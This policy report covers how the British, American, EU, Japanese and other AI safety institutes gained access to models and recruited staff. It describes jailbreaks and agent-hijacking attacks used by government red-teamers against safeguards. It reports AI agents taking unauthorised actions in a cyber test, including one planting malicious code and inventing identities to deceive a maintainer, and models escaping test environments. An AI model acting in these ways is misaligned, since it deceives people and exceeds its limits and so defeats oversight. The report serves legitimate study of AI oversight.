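In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic visited Rishi Sunak in Downing Street, according to Perrigo's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025). The next month Sunak announced that their companies would give British researchers early access to new models, according to the New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023).

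The companies expanded their promise of access at Bletchley Park on 2 November. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety. He announced that governments and companies would test models together before release, and that the companies present would "deepen the privileged access" Britain had. He wanted the new institute to be ready for the next generation of models, due in 2024. He set no minimum length for a test and didn't say whether testers would get versions without safeguards.

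Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to giving pre-release access to their models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. The commitment was voluntary, so a company that broke it risked little more than bad publicity.

### Spring 2024: one company delivers

The bad publicity came within six months. According to a summary in AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Meta is not on the Ada Lovelace Institute's list, so it may have promised less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

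Anthropic released Claude 3, which the newsletter considered the most powerful publicly available language model at the time, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Timing makes it difficult because a company finishes a model shortly before it wants to sell it. Testing the finished model delays the launch, but earlier testing covers only an unfinished version.

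OpenAI reached a deal with the British institute in June 2024, according to *OpenAI open to federal safety testing*, an article on the news site Techstrong.ai. By late August, Anthropic was also sharing some of its models with the institute, according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024).

### The American agreements and two joint tests

On 29 August 2024 the American institute signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the two companies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for giving the institute access to "major new models" before and after release. The institute would work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback. NIST didn't announce how long each test would last or which safeguards the companies would remove. Clark now praised the institute's "wide expertise" and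 looked forward to rigorous tests before widespread deployment.

The institutes first used this access together to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the testing time only as "a limited period". Staff ran trial versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks, looked for faults that might be holding the model back, fixed the prompts and test environments, and then ran the full set. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards, and the institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

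NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes' public summary, mentions no version of the model with its safeguards removed. The institutes attacked the built-in safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The US institute used publicly available jailbreaks, and the UK institute added some of its own. Both institutes routinely got past the safeguards.

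The model's hacking results were close to those of the best older model. It solved 32.5% of the American institute's 40 challenges and the older model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. On a group of British challenges above beginner level, it scored 36%, compared with 29% for the best older model. The American institute published its biology results, but UK AISI did not.

For the second joint test, OpenAI gave the institutes an early version of its o1 model, which went on sale on 5 December. The early version lacked the full set of safeguards planned for the public version (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes tested it on biology, hacking and software development, again in "a limited period". This time they didn't test the safeguards, presumably because OpenAI hadn't finished them.

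The early version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better at using tools might score higher. Clark's complaint applied here in practice, because the institutes had to test a version that customers would never use in order to report to OpenAI before the model's release.

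With ten attempts at each of the 40 American hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 (45%) and the best other model solved 14 (35%). The standard error on each score was roughly eight percentage points. In the British tests, however, o1 solved 79% of the challenges at the technical non-expert level and the best other model solved 90%. Both solved 46% at the next level up. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read transcripts of o1's attempts for the American institute, so it had help from elsewhere in government as well as from its own recruits.

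### Longer and deeper access in 2025

In its next project with OpenAI, the British institute spent about three months attacking the company's protections against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, in July and of GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI would strengthen a safeguard, and the institute would attack it again.

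UK AISI had access to helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the monitors, which are separate models that check conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI disabled certain protections so that testers could examine the others, and turned off the system that bans abusive accounts. A real attacker would have had none of these advantages. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

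CAISI's work with OpenAI that July was narrower. The center got early access to ChatGPT Agent to study how the system fitted together, then attacked the released version. Its staff found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. When they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which feeds an AI agent instructions its user never gave, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

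Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the models ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against each added defence. They could also see the filters' scores, which showed when an attempt was getting closer to working. In one attack, testers falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed the material. Another attack was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. The company described about a year of collaboration, with daily contact in critical phases.

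UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. By then, government specialists were finding flaws in the companies' products in return.

### New American terms, and a British refusal

After Donald Trump took office, the American institute, CAISI, also renegotiated its 2024 partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026). NIST gave no date for the renegotiation, but the plan came out in July 2025, so the new terms probably date from the second half of that year or early 2026. A spokesperson confirmed only that the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps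 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The main news that day was that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed similar agreements. These allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, and to do some of the testing on classified systems. Other agencies can send evaluators. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, but did not specify which companies did so or for how long. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Transformer reported that later that month the Department of Commerce removed the section of its website about the three agreements and gave no reason.

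Britain's access became less certain that autumn. In June the American government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations only, without letting UK AISI test it first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on the *Financial Times*. ITPro called this the first time that the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, but if Politico's report about Claude 3 was right, it had happened at least once before.

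Anthropic has not explained the decision. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani account of the same *Financial Times* story, but this is unconfirmed. Another possible reason is a cyber test whose results UK AISI had published weeks earlier. For that test, the institute had turned on internet access and turned off the companies' cyber safeguards. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept it. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, which might explain a missed cyber test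 but would hardly have stopped the institute from testing the model's knowledge of biology.

### Did personal ties produce the access?

The argument for personal ties holds only if institute staff knew people at the labs, the labs trusted them for that reason, and the labs would probably have refused without that trust.

The acquaintance is easy to establish, since Irving, Leung and Christiano had all worked at OpenAI, Irving and Christiano alongside Amodei.

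There is little evidence that hiring from the labs made companies trust the institutes. The closest is Ian Hogarth's remark in October 2023 that researchers had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote his taskforce. The companies themselves praised expertise, with OpenAI crediting the governments with knowledge of machine learning, national security and metrology, the science of measurement. Anthropic did write of "trusted government red-teamers", but only after a year of working with them. Companies would be unlikely to admit publicly that they had done a favour for old colleagues, so their silence is weak evidence that trust played no part. Trust and expertise are also hard to separate, because someone who learned to test models at OpenAI would have made friends there too.

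Some dates fit the argument that hiring from the labs helped the institutes get access to models. The American institute signed its first agreements four months after Christiano arrived, with the two companies he knew best. OpenAI's deal with the British institute came two months after Irving joined. But the AI summit in Seoul and an embarrassing Politico story also came that spring, and either could have pushed OpenAI to sign sooner. Leung had already been at the British institute for about half a year when Politico found that OpenAI, her former employer, had shared nothing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also made their original promise of access in June 2023, when Hogarth's only frontier researcher was a PhD student.

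Google DeepMind may have delivered early because the taskforce already employed at least one person with DeepMind experience, or because DeepMind is a London company with a particular interest in good relations with the British government.

Companies with few alumni in the institutes also agreed to give CAISI access, so knowing the staff does not seem to have been a requirement. None of the senior staff whom either institute announced by name came from xAI, and hardly any came from Microsoft, yet both companies signed with CAISI on the same day. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, had made his career in government science. News that the White House was considering government clearance of new models had broken one day before the signing, according to Axios. The three agreements must have been under negotiation before then, but the companies may well have anticipated the idea and preferred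 a voluntary arrangement.

Meta fits the personal-ties argument better. It had few known alumni in the institutes, it shared nothing before release in early 2024, and it wasn't among the companies in the May 2026 announcement. However, Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models, so the institutes could test them freely after release. Meta also doesn't reject all outside testers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the private firm Irregular took part in a cyber evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model.

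The Mythos 5.1 decision also counts against the argument. Anthropic's chief executive had known Irving for years, and the British institute was advertising the Anthropic alumni on its staff, yet Anthropic left it out. Irving's departure from the institute in 2026 does not easily explain the change, because he had also worked at OpenAI, which let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month.

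Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that METR, formerly Christiano's evaluation team, has pre-release access at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists it beside the two government institutes. METR has no government minister backing it, so its access suggests that companies may open their models to outsiders without political pressure. Here too, it is unclear whether they did so because of METR's founder or its tests.

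Personal ties probably made the first conversations easier and the tests better, but the claim that companies would have refused access without them is much weaker. It looks wrong for xAI and Microsoft. It can't be checked for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, because the institutes always had someone on staff whom the companies knew when they asked for access. The companies also had reasons to cooperate that didn't depend on who worked at the institutes. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, for example, calls for the federal government to lead testing through a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national system that would incorporate the approaches of state laws. A company that would rather be tested by one body than by many has good reason to cooperate with CAISI.

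### Britain and the United States compared

Both institutes had lab alumni in senior technical posts, so such ties can't easily explain why their results differed. The institutes differ most in money, staff and freedom to publish.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | £66 million, or about $89 million | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third as many |
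| Best-known lab alumni | Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung | Paul Christiano |
| Own reports on models | Still publishing in autumn 2026 | Stopped in June 2026 |
| Vulnerabilities credited in the GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 reports, according to Transformer | Several in each | None |

Transformer puts the funding gap at almost sixfold, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at about eightfold. Most of the difference arises because Transformer counts the $10 million that the government's Technology Modernization Fund lent CAISI over two years, and ABC News does not.

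The credited findings come from the safety reports that companies publish with their models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report has sections on UK AISI's work on alignment and on monitorability, which is how easily people can spot bad behaviour from a model's reasoning. In July, Anthropic credited the institute with tests of Claude Opus 5 in simulated computer networks. Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to CAISI in either the GPT-5.6 report or the one on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

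That silence was a change from September 2025, when OpenAI described CAISI's two discoveries in ChatGPT Agent in detail and Anthropic credited its findings to both institutes jointly. NIST could cite both accounts in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). As recently as April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report included separate sections on cyber evaluations by CAISI and by UK AISI. Christiano was still at CAISI in July, and its budget had not collapsed in the three months since April, so a loss of lab experience or money does not explain why the credits stopped.

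The Trump administration's June order that CAISI stop publishing its model assessments is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. Anthropic published its Mythos 5 report the same month, possibly before the order, and a ban on CAISI's own reports would not necessarily stop a company from describing CAISI's findings in its report. Still, secrecy was spreading. TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reported that in August the White House was sharing its new testing framework only with the companies taking part, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute told TMD that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know".

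An institute may therefore have had access to a model even if it isn't credited. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the government forced the model offline, according to Transformer, and it may have found a lot that isn't public. In 2024, however, the British institute withheld its biology results when the Americans published theirs, so neither government has always been the more open.

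Money and staff matter more to the depth of the work. An institute with over 100 technical staff can spend three months on one company's biological safeguards and still send people to test other models. One with around 30 has to choose between them, and CAISI was also evaluating Chinese systems such as DeepSeek. The British advantage in depth is probably real, even if the credits exaggerate it.

Political backing had different effects in the two countries. In Britain the prime minister personally obtained the companies' promises, and Leung later advised one of his successors while she was the institute's chief technology officer. In the United States, Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House came to treat CAISI's tests as a key means of deciding which models represented a leap in ability. The same summer, Transformer found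 that CAISI's results had little influence on the decision to block Anthropic's models. Both accounts can be true, since officials may ask for a test and then decide on other grounds. American political attention probably helped CAISI get models from more companies, but it also left the White House in control of what CAISI could publish about them.

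## The EU AI Office's search for technical staff from 2024

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives the AI Office a legal right to obtain models from 2 August 2026. The Office therefore had two years to find people who could test them.

### How the Office is organised

The Commission announced the Office's structure on 29 May 2024. It reorganised an existing AI unit in its digital department instead of founding a new agency, according to Euronews (2024), and put Lucilla Sioli in charge. Sioli had worked for the EU since 1997 and was already its director for AI and digital industry.

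The AI Safety unit is responsible for the most capable general-purpose models. Eunews (2024) described its job as identifying the systemic risks of these models, possible ways to reduce them, and methods of testing. The Regulation and Compliance unit shares the work of enforcing the Act. The other units mostly promote AI, for instance in robotics, weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. The office started with five units, and the Commission later added one for health and life sciences. The senior team also includes two advisers, one on science and one on international affairs.

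By mid-June the Commission had filled all the leading posts except head of AI Safety and lead scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Those were probably the two jobs that most needed a technical background. Kilian Gross, who took over regulation, had previously coordinated AI policy in the same department.

### Targets and headcounts

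The first plan, which Euronews (2024) reported in February 2024, was for about 100 staff, 80 from outside the Commission and 20 from within it. By May the target was 140, and the Office still had to recruit about 80 of them. Later headcounts come from *The European AI Office*, on the EU portal data.europa.eu; Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*; Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which summarises a parliamentary reply; and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which quotes a Commission official.

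| Date | Total staff | Plan at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 60 (140 minus the 80 still to recruit) | 140 | Euronews |
| Mid-2025 | over 100 | no figure | data.europa.eu |
| September 2025 | over 125 | 35 more by the end of 2025 | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | over 140 | no figure | Pisonero Hernández |
| August 2026 | about 145 | about 40 contract posts during 2027 | Dagens PS; European Commission |

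The Office therefore reached its original target about two years after setting it. It was slower to meet its later plans, growing by about 20 people in the eleven months after September 2025, when it had hoped to add 35 in less than four months. In November 2025 it was planning to hire another 53 people for its growing responsibilities, which included centralising enforcement and running a regulatory sandbox, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

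The total also includes many people who don't supervise AI companies. An opinion article in European Business Review complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the AI Act in December 2023 and then counted people working on international coordination and "AI for societal good". According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two enforcement units together had 71 people in August 2026, about half the Office.

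Counts of the AI Safety unit alone vary slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Parliament that it had over 40 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36, and Théophile Touzet, an AI researcher, estimated that about 35 people supervised the most powerful models. They may have counted slightly different groups, but all three figures are between 25% and 30% of the Office's staff.

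The split between technical, legal and policy staff is harder to establish. The European Commission's web page for the Office, *European AI Office*, lists technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrative assistants without numbers. Transformer reported that two hiring rounds in 2024 had brought in 27 technology specialists, equal to about a fifth of the Office's staff a year later. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". Cybersecurity skills are useful for judging whether a model can break into a computer, but training a large model or getting the best performance out of one takes different skills. UK AISI had about 90 technical staff among roughly 250 employees in August 2025, according to Transformer.

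### One hiring round, step by step

In the European Commission's summer 2026 call for contract staff, for example, applicants chose one of four profiles: technology specialist, legal officer, operations specialist or paralegal. All but the paralegals join Function Group IV. The Commission divided the technology profile into ten specialisms, including large-scale model training, red-teaming, the security of model weights and forecasting. Legal officers needed at least two or three years' relevant experience, depending on their degree, but the call set no such minimum for technology specialists.

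Applicants had until noon on 8 September to fill in an online form. They also had to register in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, because the Commission would consider only people who had done both.

The Commission keeps the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant. It may invite the "best matches" to sit EPSO's computer-based multiple-choice test, attend an interview, or both. Candidates must pass the test before taking up a post, but passing doesn't guarantee an offer. The call mentions no practical exercise comparable to UK AISI's skills tests.

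The jobs were for 2027, so successful applicants faced a wait of about four months and possibly more than a year. The Commission also reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, because the EU had not yet agreed its 2027 budget. This uncertainty would make it hard for applicants with competing offers to plan.

### The complaints, and the Commission's replies

Risto Uuk, who follows EU policy for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called the delays "concerning" and said candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Transformer disclosed when it quoted him that the institute funds Transformer's publisher. Transformer also blamed pressure to balance the nationalities of staff, on top of the rule that they must be EU citizens. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal quota existed and thought officials more likely had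 an unspoken political preference for variety. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a technology think tank, pointed to a small pool of European AI experts, many of whom prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels, or move to the United States for higher pay.

Members of the European Parliament have complained about the office's pay and staff numbers. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. Axel Voss, a German member, argued in December 2024 that the two enforcement units needed at least 200 staff. By August 2026 they had about a third of that. That autumn, Voss said enforcement was still "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank, proposed a lower minimum of 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according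 to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The Commission has mostly answered questions about its technical capacity with headcounts. In early 2024 it said that it had not counted on additional financing in the EU's budget plan for 2021 to 2027, which left little room to expand quickly. In 2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen gave the staff numbers and said that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was helping and that access to models would become mandatory in August. Her reply answered the first question better than the second, because the EU would still need staff with the skills to use that access.

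The Commission also responded by recruiting. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are probably the same posts as the 40 or so advertised for 2027. If so, none of the new staff had started when enforcement began.

### The vacant post of scientific adviser

The lead scientific adviser was to direct the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI and concentrate on testing models with the safety unit, according to the job advert that Euronews (2025) quoted. The post stayed vacant for about 26 months.

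The Commission first looked for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser only among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that an internal official with the right credentials would be very hard to find, and that scientists would be reluctant to join an office without a well-qualified scientific leader. The search found nobody suitable inside the EU institutions, and the Commission opened it to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*.

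Applications for the adviser post closed in December 2024, and the Office still had no adviser a year later. However, Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades' experience of digital policy, became its head of AI Safety in December 2025 after that post had been vacant for 18 months, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*.

Alessandro Abate finally became the AI Office's lead scientific adviser around the start of August 2026, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. He is a professor at Oxford who works on verification and control, which broadly means proving that a system will stay within set limits even when chance affects its behaviour. He applies this work to autonomous systems and AI, among other areas, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific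 Advisor at The AI Office*. The Commission had already appointed him to its new scientific panel in June, as Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* noted.

Pay probably contributed to the delay, but the Commission also lost time by restricting its first search and then took about 20 months to choose from the outside applicants.

### Where the known technical staff came from

Transformer named three recruits to the safety unit. Jan Brauner, its first member, came from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI, and Simon Möller from Google. Counting Abate, at most one of these four people is a lab alumnus under the narrow definition. Möller qualifies only if he worked for Google DeepMind and not another part of Google, which Transformer did not specify. Four people are too few to give a meaningful percentage, and the careers of most of the 27 technology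 specialists hired in 2024 are not publicly documented.

The Office also competes with UK AISI for staff. At least two of its employees moved there in 2025, according to LinkedIn posts found by Transformer, more than are known to have moved the other way. The Office started with €46.5 million, less than half the British taskforce's initial budget, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

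### Help from outside the Office

The largest source of outside expertise is a scientific panel that the AI Act requires. The European Commission (2025) set its size at 60 members, more people than the whole safety unit has. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. They have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity, advise the Office and national authorities, and can alert them to systemic risks.

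Academics are the easiest members to identify. The University of Cambridge named three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Key4biz named Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome, who studies how misinformation spreads. Universities often announce such appointments, so this sample probably underrepresents people from industry.

Panel members have already helped work out what to ask the companies, a job that a lab insider might do at another institute. After a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, they contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. But the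 panel first met in person only on 23 November, when members were still defining their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service, can run models itself. In October 2026 it was comparing Chinese, American and European systems, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). It ran the Chinese models, which anyone can download, on its own secure computers without asking their developers for special access. A Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the tests, so the tests only partly replace evaluations by the Office. ENISA was also testing a couple of Chinese models and had access to advanced ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and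 Google. The two bodies were building a platform where sectors such as energy and finance could try AI tools on mock networks.

The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to evaluate models on its behalf. The 2026 call lists "procurement and contract management" among the tasks of operations specialists, so the Office evidently expects to contract out some work, though the call doesn't specify whether this includes testing.

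### What changed on 2 August 2026

Since that date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office has been able to demand documents from companies, get access to their models for evaluation, order them to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Officials can also interview company staff during an investigation.

The Office starts with a written request that must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information it receives isn't enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself. This sequence, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, suits an office with more lawyers and policy officials than machine-learning engineers.

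The Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale, and Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that it went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. By early December, the only known enforcement actions were requests of this kind, and no fine or compulsory evaluation had been announced.

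The staff can use the power to ask questions, and they used it quickly. It is less clear whether they can use the power to evaluate models. A few dozen people can run ready-made tests on a public model, perhaps with Britain's Inspect software, but a project like UK AISI's three months on OpenAI's biological safeguards would occupy a large part of the safety unit. These limits force choices about what to supervise. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist spending all its supervision on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks are in the headlines.

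More staff wouldn't fix one limit on the Office's legal right of access to models. According to a *New York Times* investigation that Uuk summarised, the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. The British institute often tests models before release, by agreement.

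## How Japan, Korea, Canada, Singapore, France and India staffed their institutes

Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and India avoided much of the hiring trouble that the EU AI Office had. Most of the people who work for their institutes already had jobs elsewhere, and many kept them.

None of the six governments seems to have publicised hiring anyone from a frontier lab, as Hogarth did with Geoffrey Irving. Japan's director came from an insurance company, and Singapore's and South Korea's came from universities. The careers of ordinary staff are mostly not public, though, so some may have worked at frontier labs.

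| Country | Leaders | Money | Staff | Who does the technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Akiko Murakami, an executive at the insurer Sompo, earlier at IBM Japan | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget); ¥8.8 billion (fiscal 2025) | 31 in April 2026 | People on loan from companies and ministries; public research institutes; contractors |
| Singapore | Lam Kwok Yan, professor at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million from October 2022, for the whole host centre | no figure | University researchers |
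| Canada | Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, academics (research programme only) | C$50 million over five years | no figure | Researchers at universities and three AI institutes |
| South Korea | Kim Myung-joo, previously professor at Seoul Women's University | no figure | 8 at the start, about 30 planned | Staff of a public research institute |
| France | Two government departments jointly | no figure | no figure | Staff of four existing public bodies |
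| India | The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | no figure | no figure | Partner institutions |

### Japan

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) on 14 February 2024, two months after the prime minister asked for one. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which oversees the IPA. Ten ministries and agencies took part at first, along with five public research and technology bodies.

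Japan AISI (2024) described its office as mainly people on secondment from companies and ministries, plus IPA staff. Murakami, the director, worked at IBM Japan from 1999, starting in its research laboratory, and moved to the insurer Sompo in 2021. She stayed at Sompo when she took charge of the institute in 2024, and the company has since made her its group chief data officer, according to Japan AISI's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026). Kenji Hiramoto, the first secretary general, began his career at the technology company NTT DATA and later advised the government on IT for more than a decade. He also ran another IPA centre while working for the institute, according to Japan AISI (2025).

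Japan AISI had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in January 2025 and 31 in April 2026, some of whom also held posts at the IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) attributed its difficulty in hiring to a shortage of AI specialists and partly to "restrictions on the treatment of civil servants". The report also listed as a problem that decisions passed through many layers because the participating organisations had different rules for handling information.

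In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening Japan AISI, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that the institute had been unable to build its own evaluation tools or carry out its own evaluations. Japan's public research institutes had the necessary knowledge, but Japan AISI wasn't directing their work and could only use their results. It also wasn't checking models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of staff and money, which had left the institute writing guides for companies.

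Japan AISI released its testing software free of charge in September 2025 and described it with the words "we developed" in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The Cabinet Office, however, cites a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful information, which NEC and other contractors built and the institute published under its own name. The two descriptions probably refer to the same software. NEC also develops language models, so an evaluator that relies on it for tools has a conflict of interest to manage, even though no American lab is involved. In October 2025 the institute also set up a task force of about ten AI companies to suggest improvements to the software.

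The staff seem better placed to work on technical standards. Members of the institute's standards team act as secretaries for an international committee on AI standards and two of its working groups, and they chair the committees drafting two Japanese standards. This work suits people who know their industry and how ministries work, and it doesn't require experience training large models.

#### The plan to expand

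On 19 December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for the institute to grow to 60 people. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200, the size she attributed to the British institute. The Cabinet Office plans a slower expansion, to 60 people in the fiscal year that began in April 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

The budget of Japan's AISI grew faster than its staff. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 gave the institute ¥8.8 billion, 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate of about ¥200 to the pound, this is £44 million, or two-thirds of UK AISI's annual budget, for an institute with about 30 people. A team that small can't do that much work itself. Under METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan for one part of the expansion, the money goes through the IPA to private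 contractors, who are to deliver three sets of test data, a program for evaluating models, a guide and a tool for assessing newer AI systems, and research on certification.

The Cabinet Office also began asking ministries in February 2026 to lend the institute 13 people for a year or two each. Five would write guidelines for fields such as healthcare and robotics and work on data quality and certification. Three would handle administration, three would work on security, one would deal with foreign institutes, and one would survey how people use and misuse AI. The Cabinet Office expected them to be mid-ranking officials, so few were likely to have experience of testing models. If all 13 arrived and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people, 16 short of its first target.

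The institute was therefore also recruiting technical specialists, mainly researchers. The party committee wanted it to be free to pay Japanese and foreign experts more than civil servants earn. In March 2026 the IPA created a post for AI experts at the institute, with contracts of up to five years, under its *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構特定任期付職員（AIセーフティ・インスティテュート専門職）に関する規程* (2026). In an earlier recruitment pamphlet, Japan AISI (2025) told applicants that developing AI products was exciting, but that building the foundations beneath them was work for people with a strong sense of mission, an argument Hogarth also used in Britain.

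By July 2026 the institute had replaced the seven teams in that pamphlet with three, one of them for evaluation and research. On 29 October 2025, when Dario Amodei visited Takaichi, Anthropic and Japan AISI signed a memorandum on sharing information, developing evaluation tools and exchanging views about future technology. The Cabinet Office's summary of the main terms doesn't include access to unreleased models. The Cabinet Office does hope that the institute will evaluate new products from companies that sign such memorandums, and the party committee wanted developers everywhere to commission tests from the institute before releasing their models.

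### Singapore

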